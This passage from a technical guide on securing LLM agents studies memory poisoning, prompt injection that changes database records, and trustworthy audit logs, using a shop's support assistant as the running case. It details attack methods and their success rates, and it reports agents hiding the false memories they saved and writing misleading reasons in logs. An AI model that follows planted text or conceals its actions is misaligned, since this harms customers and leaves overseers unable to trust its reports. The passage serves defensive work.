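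Hostile text can also persist within a single task. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that in four-step tasks, injections against undefended agents succeeded 61% of the time if they arrived at the first step, 15% at the second and 6% at the third. Wen and colleagues attribute the decline to the model rereading the injected text at every later step, although the tasks may have differed in other ways.

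### False facts, hostile instructions and false authority

Poisoned entries differ in what the shop can check them against.

| Kind of entry | Example | How the shop can deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | The customer's last machine arrived broken | Compare it with the order and claims records |
| Hostile instruction | Skip the photo check for this customer | Refuse to take rules from customers' tickets |
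| False claim of authority | A manager approved refunds without checks | Look for the approval in the staff system |

A false claim of authority is hard to filter because it gives no orders and reads like an ordinary business record. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) wrote two versions of each attack, one that gave orders and one that stated false facts or made polite requests. When they asked a GPT model to look for prompt injection, it flagged 85% of the versions that gave orders but only 6% of the others. DataFilter, a model trained to detect injections, flagged no attacks of either kind.

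### Poisoning by ordinary users

When many people share an agent's memory, an attacker may need only a normal account to corrupt it. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers hospital staff's questions about patients and stores past questions as examples to use when answering any user. The attacker tells the agent that one patient's data has moved to another patient's number. If the agent saves this claim, a doctor who later asks about the first patient may get the second patient's records.

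The attack, called MINJA, succeeded more than 70% of the time on most datasets in its designers' tests. Sunil and colleagues repeated it with 50 wordings. When the memory was empty, it succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on a small Llama model. When they added six genuine entries, two of them about the targeted patient, success fell to about 7% and 0%, respectively.

The genuine entries helped because the agent retrieved only the three stored questions most similar to the new one. The agent judged similarity by how many characters differed, and the poisoned entries matched poorly because they mentioned a second patient number. Doubling the number of poisoning messages made little difference, but retrieving more entries helped the attacker. When the agent retrieved ten, the attack succeeded 38% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama.

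Sunil and colleagues are too optimistic in concluding that a hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to poison. In their test, only entries about the same patient competed with the false one, and a new patient has no earlier entries. They also tested only one pair of patients and one question. The shop has no such protection, because its program loads all of a customer's notes, so the false one doesn't have to compete with the others.

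### Emails that plant false memories

GhostWriter, an attack by Torres and colleagues, targets personal assistants that read email and calendar invitations. In one scenario, an email says that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant saves the new address, which belongs to the attacker, and uses it when the user later asks the assistant to write to the colleague.

Across five memory systems and four models, the agents saved the planted text about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time. A standard injection was saved about as often but later worked in at most 17% of tests, mainly because the agents seldom retrieved it. To make retrieval more likely, the method includes rewording the email until it resembles the request that should bring it back, using a public collection of business email as a guide.

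The agents' memories covered only five simulated working days. After several years of use, many more genuine messages would compete for retrieval, so GhostWriter might succeed less often.

Competition matters less when a false memory is saved in a file that the agent loads every time. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests MemGhost, an attack that aims to plant such a memory, on OpenClaw and other personal agents. The attacker sends one email and gets no feedback. To succeed, the email must make the agent save the false memory, keep the agent from revealing this in its reply, and change what the agent does in a later session.

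Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write such emails by practising on an imitation agent, then tested it with 56 new false memories. When the agent checked the inbox on a schedule, with no user present, the full attack succeeded 87.5% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 71.4% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a user had asked it to check the inbox, the rates were 75.0% and 48.2%. Simple handwritten injections failed every time on both models, so testing with only those would have made these agents look safe.

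These rates apply only to false memories already known to work. The researchers started with 200 and kept the 108 that changed GPT-5.4's behaviour when placed directly in its memory. The results therefore show how well an email can plant an effective false memory, but are weaker evidence of how many falsehoods would be effective. Newer models may also resist better. The attack doesn't depend entirely on files that load every time, though, since it still succeeded 85.7% of the time in scheduled checks when the agent had to search a separate memory database.

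### When a summary loses its source

A memory can become dangerous even if nobody tried to attack it. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) study what they call authority collapse, in which a summary keeps a claim but omits who made it. "The user lives in Seattle" justifies changing an address if the user said it, but not if it came from an outside report that the user never confirmed.

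The researchers built 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contain the same claim, but in one the user makes it, and in the other it comes from a source that can't authorise the later action. Each of seven models summarised the conversations under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from existing memory software. In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, some summaries gave a claim more authority than its source had.

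On average, the models recorded 17.8% of the unauthorised claims with too much authority. They kept another 8.2% with the source intact and left out the remaining 74%, so much of the apparent safety came from omitting claims. When the researchers required the models to keep the claim, the share recorded with too much authority rose to 55.8%. It fell to 9.9% when the researchers also told the models to record the speaker and any endorsement.

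The models could not recover the lost source later. Given memories without a source, they took the forbidden action 50.3% of the time and the permitted action 49.4% of the time. Naming the source in the text of the memory only reduced forbidden actions to 40.5%. Beginning a note with "the customer says" helps, but the shop can't rely on the model to treat that note differently.

### Poisoned reference documents

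Summaries also carry hostile text from reference documents into memory. Ouyang and Hou (2026) tested this in *Memlineage* with a document from an outside supplier. In the first session, an agent retrieves the document and saves a summary. In the second, it retrieves only the summary and may then send an email that the document was designed to trigger. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex tried to send the email in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10. GPT-5.2 never did.

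Deleting the document after the first session would not have helped, because the agent no longer needed it. The samples are small. The test also starts with the agent retrieving the document, so it doesn't show how often one false page would turn up in searches of a large collection. An attacker can make the page turn up more often by repeating likely questions in it, much as the EchoLeak email covered many office topics.

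A supplier could use this route against the shop by writing in a product description that the shop pays for repairs the manufacturer should cover. The assistant might then give the wrong answer to every customer who asks about the product, and might save that answer in their notes.

### Restricting who and what may write

The shop can prevent some poisoning by limiting what each source may change. A customer's ticket may add notes only to that customer's file, not to the knowledge base. Staff approve supplier text before it is added, and the program keeps the approved version so that the supplier's later edits aren't added without approval.

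These limits confine the false note to one account but don't keep it out, since the customer is writing to their own file. The program also has to judge the content. Torres and colleagues' defence, AM-Sentry, uses a model to score each proposed memory and ordinary code to accept or reject it. Its middle setting calculates two values from scores between 0 and 1:

*usefulness = 0.6 × future value + 0.4 × reliability*

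*risk = type × (1 − origin)*

The system saves a memory if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its risk is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1, contact information 0.1 and a fact 0. The origin score is 0.5 for a client and 0.2 for an untrusted sender. If the model rates the false note as highly valuable but completely unreliable, the note's usefulness is 0.6. That is above the 0.4 threshold, so the decision depends on how the model classifies the note.

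| Classification of the false note | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction from an untrusted sender | 0.8 | Reject |
| Instruction from a client | 0.5 | Save |
| Fact from an untrusted sender | 0 | Save |

The formula treats facts as harmless, so a false approval passes if it is worded as a fact. A false email address, like the one in GhostWriter's own example, can never score above 0.1 for risk.

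The strictest setting avoids this by rejecting any memory that the model flags as potentially harmful, whatever its type. It let through an average of 15% of the poisoned memories on three models, but 77% on a small Llama model. Adding a second model call to screen memories at retrieval brought overall attack success below 12% on the three stronger models and to 20% on Llama. These attacks were not designed to get past AM-Sentry, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

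### Showing people what was saved

People can correct a false memory only if they know about it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to the user's request, asking the agent to report what it had checked and done.

| Agent and model | Full attack, normal request | Full attack, report requested | False memory saved, report requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 1.8% | 67.9% |
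| Hermes, GPT-5.4 | 51.8% | 3.6% | 87.5% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 48.2% | 23.2% | 33.9% |

The agents still saved most of the false memories, but they usually reported doing so. The study counts these attacks as failures because its definition of success requires secrecy, but a user who skims the report and misses the change would still have a poisoned memory. The report is also unreliable because the hijacked model writes it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 concealed the change in 25% of tests, even when asked directly. The program that saves the memory should notify the user itself, since it can show exactly what it saved.

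In the shop, who should review a saved note depends on who planted it. An honest customer could spot a false entry that came from a gift message, but the customer who invented the approval would want it saved. Staff should therefore review notes that mention approvals, refunds or payment details. If 20 such notes appear each day and each takes a minute to read, this adds 20 minutes of work a day.

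### Labelling where text came from

A provenance label records where a memory came from, even when the summary omits the source. When Zhan and colleagues added correct labels to memories whose text named no source, the rate of forbidden actions fell from 50.3% to 5.8%, and the rate of permitted actions rose slightly. The labels still relied on the models to follow them, and GPT-5.4 mini took the forbidden action 33% of the time. A program that checks the labels itself would remove this reliance on the model.

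To assign the labels in a complete test, one model identified the message that supported each memory, and ordinary code chose the label based on that message's role. Forbidden actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, while the share of permitted tasks the agent completed stayed at about 40%. About 0.6% of the 4,453 memories, or roughly 27, received labels that gave them too much authority, though none of these led to a forbidden action in the test.

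The shop can't copy this labelling policy, because the policy treats anything the user says as authorised. That suits a personal assistant, but in the shop it would give the false note the highest authority. A customer can authorise a change to their own contact preferences but not an exemption from the refund rules. The label on the note should therefore be "customer's claim", with a list of the decisions it may support.

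### How MemLineage traces a memory to its source

Labels are easy to lose when a model summarises one memory into another. Ouyang and Hou's system, MemLineage, records the ancestry of every entry so that untrusted origins remain visible.

1. Each permitted writer, such as the user, the agent or a tool, has a private cryptographic key. The writer signs every new entry, and the signature covers the text, the trust label and the links to earlier entries. Anyone who alters the entry makes the signature invalid.
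2. The program adds a fingerprint of the signed entry to a log that only grows. A deletion appears there as a new record.
3. When the agent writes an entry after reading others, the program links the new entry to them. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much the earlier text influenced the new one. The simplest version gives every link a weight of 1, and another asks a second model to estimate it.
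4. The program ignores links at or below a chosen threshold. The new entry takes the least trusted label among the remaining sources.
5. At retrieval, the program checks the signature and the log, then adds the entry to the context with its label.
6. Before a sensitive tool runs, a gate checks whether the call relies on untrusted memories. It can allow or refuse the call, ask the user, remove the untrusted text and try again, or replace an untrusted value with a trusted one.

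In the false note example, the customer's ticket is initially labeled "external", and both the note and any later summary of the customer's file inherit that label. The agent's valid signature identifies it as the note's writer, while the links trace the claim back to the ticket.

Ouyang and Hou compared this with signatures alone on three simulated attacks.

| Defence | Entry from an unregistered writer | Poisoned entry the agent saved | Hostile text the agent summarised |
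|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Signatures only | Blocked | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| MemLineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

These tests used a script in place of a real model as the agent, so they show that the rules work as designed but not how often real models would be fooled. MemLineage blocked every attempt in the live test with the supplier's document, but with only 20 trials on GPT-5.3-Codex, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16%. MemLineage adds a negligible delay of about 0.2 milliseconds when saving an entry and 0.7 milliseconds when checking eight.

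The protection depends on keeping the keys safe and recording every important link. MemLineage labels an entry as trusted if no link is above the threshold, so a missing link can make hostile text look safe. Long chains of summaries also make hostile text look safe when a model estimates the weights. If the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later one is 30% weaker, the fifth has a weight of 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the program ignores that link and the warning disappears. Giving every link a weight of 1 avoids this but labels more harmless entries as untrusted.

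The gate also checks only for untrusted memories mentioned in the call's arguments, such as a payment recipient or an amount. In the shop's refund call, the order number and amount are genuine and come from the order database. The false note affects only the decision to make the refund, so the gate could let the call through. The shop can fix this by requiring the call to include the reason for skipping a check and accepting that reason only from the staff system.

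### Keeping facts apart from rules

The assistant needs to remember which coffee machine a customer owns, but it doesn't need to learn refund rules from tickets. The shop can limit notes to fixed fields, such as product owned, preferred language and unresolved problem, which leaves no field for the false note. It can keep its rules in code or in documents that only staff can edit.

Wen and colleagues apply a similar idea while an agent is working. Like CaMeL, their system has a separate model read untrusted text and return only values in an agreed format, so a false value in the right format still gets through. Isolation alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.2%, and further checks reduced it to 0.8% without reducing the number of tasks completed.

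A free-text field makes the attack possible again, because the model could write the approval under "unresolved problem". Fixed choices are safer, but they leave out details that make the assistant useful, such as a customer's explanation that a fault appears only when the machine is cold. The shop could keep such descriptions in a field that the refund program never reads.

Telling the model to treat memories as examples is a weaker form of this separation. ExpeL, which stores past actions as examples, was the least vulnerable to GhostWriter overall of the memory systems Torres and colleagues tested, but it still followed a standard injection 92% of the time.

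### Expiring weakly supported entries

Some false notes will get past the other controls, and an expiry date limits how long they last. Sunil and colleagues propose a trust score that falls with age, so that the agent stops retrieving an entry once its score drops below a cutoff. This works only if the initial score is sensible. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system saved 54 poisoned entries and gave them all the maximum score of 1.0. If scores halved every 90 days, those entries would stay above a cutoff of 0.5 for three months, long enough for someone to commit refund fraud.

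Evidence is a better basis than a model's confidence for deciding which entries to keep. The shop could delete a customer's claim after 30 days unless an order record or a staff member confirms it. Repetition by the same customer must not count as confirmation, or the fraudster could prevent the note's deletion by sending a message every month. Entries that the assistant derived from the note shouldn't count either. This rule would delete the false approval after a month, but it would also delete an honest customer's account of a fault if nobody had checked it.

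### Rechecking authority when a memory leads to an action

The refund program already looks for approvals in the staff system, which keeps the false note from causing a refund even if every other control has failed. The program should also require the approval to be current, because a genuine one may have expired since the assistant saved it.

Staff who review refunds could still mistake the note for a decision by the shop, so their screen should mark saved notes, like the ticket itself, as the customer's words.

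Some uses of a memory can't be checked this way. If a poisoned article leads the assistant to give wrong advice about cleaning a coffee machine, there is no tool call and no approval record. To protect the knowledge base, the shop relies mainly on controlling who can edit it.

### What strict filters cost

A filter can prevent memory poisoning by saving nothing. Sunil and colleagues' trust filter nearly did this on GPT-4o-mini, rejecting all 23 memories it examined, including harmless ones. Zhan and colleagues found the same problem when they gave every memory the lowest authority of any source in the conversation. Forbidden actions fell to 5.1%, but so did permitted ones.

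More selective defences interfere less with legitimate use. AM-Sentry's stricter settings reduced a measure of answer quality by only 0.01 to 0.04 on most models, although the test used the researchers' own simulated working week. Ouyang and Hou tested 13 legitimate actions in which trusted and untrusted material appeared together. A rule that refused any action after the agent had read untrusted text blocked all 13, while checking each value separately allowed 9. MemLineage's strictest option for missing links also blocked a reminder that the user had saved directly.

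Suppose the shop's assistant saves 400 notes a day and four contain a false claim. A filter that misses 15% of the false notes lets through about 220 a year. If it also rejects 5% of genuine notes, the shop loses about 7,200 of them a year, and many of the customers they describe will have to explain their problem again. Because the refund program checks approvals itself, the 220 false notes can't trigger a refund that staff haven't approved. The shop can therefore use a more lenient filter for notes about products and preferences, and keep the strict one for notes that mention approvals or payments.

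## Keeping business records correct

The refund checks compare a customer's claim with the order database and the staff system, so they depend on those records being correct. The assistant can change some of the records itself, because it has a customer records tool that updates addresses. A well-formed, permitted call to that tool can still store false information.

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes an AI travel agent that the security company built with invented customers. Clients could use the agent to edit their reservations, for example to change the dates, but the editing action also covered the price. A tester told the agent to change a price from $1,000 to $0, and it did. The agent had permission to edit reservations and zero is a valid number, so nothing in the system rejected the change.

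### Why wrong records surface late

Unlike a failed write, a false one produces no error message, and the resulting row looks ordinary. Suppose hidden text in a gift message makes the assistant change the delivery address on an honest customer's order. The new address is a real street in the right format, so the warehouse prints it on a label, the carrier copies it, and nobody notices until the customer asks where the parcel is. If the wrong value favours the customer, as with the free trip, the only person who knows about it has no reason to report it.

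Fraud by employees gives a rough idea of how long such entries can last, because it also relies on records that look routine. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study of 2,402 cases, found that a typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and almost a third of those tips came from customers and vendors. Frauds through an AI agent may last longer or shorter than that, but the shop should at least make it easy for customers to report a wrong record.

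Models can also damage data without an attacker. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs, and even the leading ones had corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content by the end. The errors were sparse but severe, and they built up without warning. Updating one field in a database gives a model fewer chances to introduce errors than rewriting a document does, so the shop shouldn't expect the same rate.

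### From a request to a changed record

The shop's tools run queries that a developer wrote. Some companies let the model write the query instead, so people can ask for anything in the database.

1. The program puts the user's request into the context, along with the names of the tables and columns.
2. The model writes a query in SQL, the language that programs use to read and change databases.
3. The program sends the query to the database with its own credentials.
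4. The database checks the syntax, the permissions and any rules about the data, then runs the query.
5. The program adds the result to the context, and the model writes an answer or another query.

The database has no record of what the user asked for, so at step 4 it can't detect a query that does something else. The old remedy for SQL injection, sending the command and the visitor's text separately, doesn't help if the model writes the command.

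In 2023, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues first studied how prompt injection could change database records, using a chatbot for a job-listings site (*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, 2025). They gave the chatbot's database account full permissions to see whether the model alone could prevent harm. They repeated each of seven attacks 30 times. All succeeded every time, except one that worked in only 60% of attempts on one of the two chatbot designs. With the default instructions, a plain request was enough to change another user's phone number. Even after the researchers told the model to refuse all changes, a message containing an invented record of a successful deletion led it to delete a table.

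In the attack most harmful to business records, the attacker put instructions in a job advert. When another user asked the chatbot about vacancies, the instructions made it replace a third person's email address with the attacker's, which could let the attacker take over that person's account. The chatbot then answered the user's question without mentioning the advert.

Pedro and colleagues tried four defences. A read-only account blocked the four attacks that altered the database. Rewriting each query to cover only the user's own rows stopped two data thefts, as did loading the user's data into the context in advance. A second model that inspected query results caught the two planted attacks, but the researchers warn that an attacker could fool it too.

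### Evidence from newer models

Newer models resist the simplest of these messages. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) had no success with techniques similar to those from 2023. In April 2026, they tried to cause the same harm through web requests instead of SQL. The target was a concert-ticket assistant with one tool, which fetched any web address the model supplied. Because the tool ran on the company's server, it could also reach an internal administration service that could delete users and events.

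The researchers ran five scenarios on seven models. In four, the attacker typed into the chat to probe for open ports, read user records, delete data, or delete data through an address that returned an empty response. In the fifth, the attacker planted instructions in a concert review. The researchers also tested the planted review with a stricter system prompt that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. The table gives successes out of ten for the two deletion scenarios and the review.

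| Model | Deletion with a confirmation | Deletion with an empty response | Planted review, ordinary prompt | Planted review, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

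The stricter prompt blocked every direct attack on every model. It protected GPT-oss against the planted review but not Llama, which failed all ten trials, up from six with the ordinary prompt. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all five scenarios even with the ordinary prompt. However, each set of ten trials took place in a single conversation, so an early success or refusal may have influenced later ones.

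Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend stronger defences in the application and the network but didn't test them. For web requests, the program should build the address itself and the network should block internal destinations. For SQL, they recommend read-only accounts, a list of permitted tables and a program that rejects destructive queries. Network rules do little to protect the database, because the assistant has to reach it to work.

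### An overloaded database and a missing condition

Van hamme and colleagues' booking platform shows two ways a database can fail. Its website, payment system and reports all use the same database.

In the first case, a competitor hides an instruction in a web page that the developer asks the agent to research. The agent follows it and runs a valid query that pairs every booking with every other. The query changes no data, but with 100,000 bookings it produces 10 billion pairs and uses up the database's capacity until the platform stops working for everyone. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add that a few planted values in a column that links two tables can make a query use orders of magnitude more computing resources. The model can't easily predict this because it has little information about how the data is distributed.

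The second case involves no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, and the model writes an update that omits the "unpaid" condition. The database cancels paid bookings too. Customers get false cancellation notices, the payment system tries to refund completed transactions, and the revenue report is wrong.

Van hamme and colleagues score the overload at 9 on MATRA's scale, which multiplies likelihood by impact. The score falls to 3 with a time limit on queries, a check of each query's estimated resource use before it runs, and a cap on connections. They score the wrongful cancellations at 6 because they consider the model's mistake only moderately likely. A read-only account reduces that score to 3.

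Each control blocks a step the harm requires. The time limit keeps the overloading query from using up the database's capacity, and the read-only account keeps the faulty update from writing to the database. Swapping them would not work, because the query only reads and the update may finish in a fraction of a second.

The second pair of scores may be too high. Van hamme and colleagues rate accidental damage to the database as moderate in their impact table but use the high rating for deliberate damage in this scenario. With a moderate impact, the score would fall from 4 to 2. The read-only account also prevents the agent from cancelling bookings that are actually unpaid. Alternatively, they suggest holding the update until a person confirms it, which lets the agent keep cancelling bookings but depends on that person noticing the mistake.

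### What each protection catches

The table compares seven protections on these two cases and on the false delivery address. The address is the hardest to catch because it is plausible and breaks no rule.

| Protection | Overloading query | Update with a missing condition | Plausible false address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only account | Misses it | Blocks it | Blocks it, along with genuine changes |
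| Fixed queries | Block it | Block it | Miss it |
| Database constraints | Miss it | Block it if a rule covers paid bookings | Miss it |
| Limit on rows changed | Misses it | Blocks it if the limit is low enough | Misses it |
| Staged write | Misses it | Exposes it if the reviewer sees the affected rows | Exposes it if the customer has to confirm |
| Version history | Misses it | Shows it afterward | Shows the change but not that it is false |
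| Reconciliation | Misses it | Exposes it through payment records | Exposes it if someone asks the customer |

### Read-only accounts and fixed queries

The order lookup tool should connect through a read-only account. The address tool needs to write, but its account should be able to change only the address columns. Pedro and colleagues describe database permissions as applying to whole tables, but PostgreSQL, the database they used, also supports permissions on single columns. Tenable advises limiting an agent's writes to specific fields, which would have protected the price of the trip.

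An agent can report wrong figures even when the records are correct. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an attacker plants a file containing an instruction to multiply all revenue by 1.5. The agent reads the true figures and reports inflated ones. A read-only account doesn't prevent this, and the false figure enters the business records when somebody copies it into a budget.

With fixed queries, a developer writes the SQL and the model supplies only the values. A fixed query for cancelling unpaid bookings always includes the unpaid condition, so the model can't omit it. Microsoft's *Introducing SQL MCP Server* (2026) describes a database connector that works similarly, with ordinary code building each query from the model's structured request. Microsoft chose not to support model-written SQL because complex queries are the most likely to contain subtle errors. The drawback, according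 to *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), is that developers have to predict all the data that future tasks will need.

### Constraints and row limits

A constraint is a rule that the database enforces on every write, whichever program sends it. Kalumin and Deshpande (2026), in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, tested what happens without constraints. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra to write updates for a database with six rules, such as a limit of five advisees per instructor. When the researchers didn't mention the rules, none of the 60 responses checked any of them. The models couldn't have known about the advisee limit, but they didn't check for duplicate ID numbers either.

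Stating the rules in the model's instructions produced inconsistent results. In 40 of 60 trials, the SQL changed nothing if a rule would be broken but raised no error, so an assistant could tell a customer that a change had gone through when it hadn't. In 15 other trials, the SQL raised an error if a rule would be broken. Four responses had no check, and one was empty. Some of the checks would also fail if two changes arrived at the same moment. The database is therefore a better place for such rules than the instructions.

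Most databases can require order numbers to be unique or compare values within one row, but they can't directly limit a total across several rows. To cap all refunds on an order, the shop can keep a running total in the order's own row and require that it never exceed the amount paid. The booking platform could forbid cancelling a paid booking before its refund, though staff would then have to record a refund before every genuine cancellation. If any part of an update broke one of these rules, the database would reject the whole update.

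A row limit catches mistakes that database constraints don't cover. The program makes the update provisionally, counts the changed rows and reverses the update if the count is wrong. An address change should affect exactly one row, so a count of zero means the update failed without an error. For bulk updates, somebody has to know roughly how many rows should change. If an update is meant to cancel old unpaid bookings, and only 300 of the 12,000 old bookings are unpaid, a limit of 500 stops an update that omits the unpaid condition. Asking the model for the expected number is less reliable, because it may omit the same condition again.

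### Staged writes

A staged write waits in a holding area until a person or a rule releases it into the live records. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) tie each approval to the exact change the reviewer saw. A separate component holds the credential for the final write and refuses the change if the agent altered it after the review. The researchers reconstructed approvals from 271,035 records of code reviews, translations and writing suggestions. This shows that the design can represent such decisions, but they didn't compare it with an approval system in use.

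The live record may change while a write waits for approval. For example, a parcel might leave before anyone approves its new address. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* that some changes don't affect whether an action is safe. So the program should check again whether the parcel has left, but it shouldn't reject the new address just because a colleague added a note to the order.

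Reviewers also need to see which records a query would change. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) recommends letting users review generated SQL in finance and healthcare, but a person reading a query can easily overlook a missing condition. A list of the affected bookings, with 12,000 rows and many marked "paid", makes the mistake obvious. *Skill Issues* (2026) describes a system where an agent works on a separate branch of the data and every write is recorded as a version, so a program can check the actual result.

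Staff reviewing the false delivery address would see a real street and a genuine order. Only the customer would know the address is wrong, so the program should send a confirmation request to the contact details already on file and wait to change the address until the customer logs in and agrees. If 40 customers a day change an address and a tenth don't confirm in time, four parcels a day go to the old address. The check also fails if a thief has the customer's password.

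### Version history and reconciliation

Version history keeps the old value whenever a record changes, along with the time and source of the new one. Staff can then see that an address changed an hour before dispatch and restore the correct one. The assistant's account must not be able to edit the history. Version history is less useful when a record was false from the start, because there is no correct version to restore.

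A false value can also come from a document that the model copies accurately. Suppose the shop lets an agent enter supplier invoices, and a supplier bills for 120 coffee machines after delivering 100. The number 120 meets every constraint, and an injection filter has no instruction to block. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes the general problem of false data that influences an agent's decision without posing as an instruction.

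Reconciliation means comparing records with a source that neither the agent nor the attacker can write to. The warehouse's own count would expose the invoice, and the payment provider's daily statement would expose a refund that the shop's records omit. But the comparison has to cover the fact in doubt. The coffee-machine fraud passes a check against the payment provider because both records show a $480 refund. The shop needs to verify the damage, for instance by requiring the customer to return the machine. Comparing the false delivery address with the carrier's copy wouldn't reveal the error, because the carrier got the address from the shop.

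A program can compare every payment each night, but staff have to contact customers to check other facts. If the shop changes 400 records a day and two are false, a random sample of 20 has about a 10% chance of including at least one false record. Staff who check a new sample every day have about a 95% chance of finding one within a month. If each check takes three minutes, this takes an hour a day. Staff could instead spend that hour checking addresses changed shortly before dispatch, which would expose stolen parcels sooner but leave other false records unchecked.

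## Keeping an audit log that can be trusted

When reconciliation exposes a false record, staff use the audit log to find out where it came from and what else the attacker did. The shop's log can mislead them because the model writes the reason for each action and may repeat an attacker's claim, as it did for the coffee-machine refund.

### What the log has to answer

Suppose the customer with the coffee machine tries again with a photo of somebody else's broken machine. The message still mentions a supervisor's approval. The claim passes the program's checks. The refund is over $100, so a member of staff has to approve it. They do, and the shop pays. Two months later, a colleague notices the same photo in another ticket. An investigator needs answers to six questions.

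| Question | What the program records | Entry for this refund |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model read? | Each item in the context, with its source label and fingerprint | System prompt, version 41 (shop); ticket 88213 and photo (customer's claim); order 51907 (shop's database); no notes |
| What did it propose? | The exact tool call | Refund $480 on order 51907; model's reason: "approved by supervisor" |
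| Which rule or person allowed it? | Version of the rules, result of each check, approver | Refund rules, version 12, all checks passed; staff member 7 approved this order and amount at 14:06; approval used once |
| What ran? | The request the program sent | $480 to the original card at 14:06:31 |
| What changed? | The result, with values before and after | Provider's reference 20931; total refunded on the order rose from $0 to $480 |
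| On whose behalf? | Customer, credential and software version | Customer 3306, logged in; the shop's refund credential; assistant version 8 |

A fingerprint is a short code that the program computes from a text and that changes if the text changes. The investigator can use it to confirm that the ticket in the archive is the one the model read, so the log doesn't need its own copy.

The entry shows that the words "approved by supervisor" came from the model and that the real approval came from staff member 7, so the investigator can ask what that person saw on screen. The entry can't show which sentence led the model to propose the refund, but the model had no notes to read, so the false approval probably came from the ticket.

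Most of these fields come from two designs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system that tracks each action from proposal to effect. The system also records the software version and, when one agent delegates to another, which agent made the request. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) adds a count of how often the program has used an approval, because an agent that retries after a crash might otherwise use one approval for several payments.

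Existing logs often lack this information. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that ran an automatic monitor over logs of past agent runs. The logs rarely recorded approvals and never recorded times, so the monitor couldn't identify which risky actions somebody had allowed, and it flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

The entry also records the model's proposal separately from the request that ran. Jin and colleagues designed their software for running agents around this separation. The program should therefore also log the calls it refuses. A refused refund may show that an injection got past the model, so logging it can alert staff before another injection gets past the program too.

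### Why the program has to write the log

A hijacked model may describe its actions however the attacker wants, or conceal them, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did in the tests of planted memories. Even when a model hasn't been hijacked, its explanation of a tool call is unreliable, because it generates the explanation like any other text, without a record of what caused the call.

The program assembles the context and runs the tools, so it can fill in every field from what it sent and received, without the model needing access to the log. An agent that can run shell commands may be able to edit files on its own machine, so the log belongs on a different machine or under an account the agent can't use.

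The program also has to assign the source labels itself. In the study of past runs, one planted line with a false source caused a simple check to miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by linking each tool result to the call that produced it.

The model's explanation may still give an investigator a lead, so the log can keep it if it is clearly marked as the model's. Bindschaedler and colleagues record the proposed action but leave out the model's reasoning. That reasoning varies between models and raises privacy problems, and the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. The shop needs only the one-line reason in the refund call. Once the program fills in the other fields, that line no longer serves as the official explanation, which removes the scenario that gave the audit log its risk score of 9.

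### Why a log of tool calls is not enough

Suppose a customer's false claim enters the assistant's notes in March and contributes to a refund in May. A log of tool calls would show the refund but not the note or the ticket the note came from.

Shah and Kathrotia tested how much this matters in 240 simulated runs, half of which contained a fault. The faults included injected text with a false source, a summary that dropped a user's instruction, and an approval that an agent reused after a rollback. They compared their own records with a log of tool calls and with OpenTelemetry, a common standard for tracing what software does.

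| Log | Faulty runs detected, of 120 | Harmless runs flagged, of 120 | Faulty step identified, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| OpenTelemetry | 28 | 42 | 13 |
| Full records | 118 | 0 | 118 |

When the researchers removed the fields that link each output to its inputs, the full records identified the faulty step in only 58 runs. For the shop, these fields link the refund to the note and the note to the ticket.

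The researchers planted the kinds of fault their records were designed to capture, so a log will explain fewer than 98% of real incidents. The poor result for tool calls is more informative, because it shows how many failures begin before the agent calls a tool. The extra records are small, averaging 524 bytes, and most kinds typically took 12 to 22 microseconds to write.

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain-text log for one safety check, they got 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search by field returned only the correct entry. The researchers wrote the queries themselves and didn't test a mature audit product, so a company that already uses such a product would gain less.

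### Hash chains

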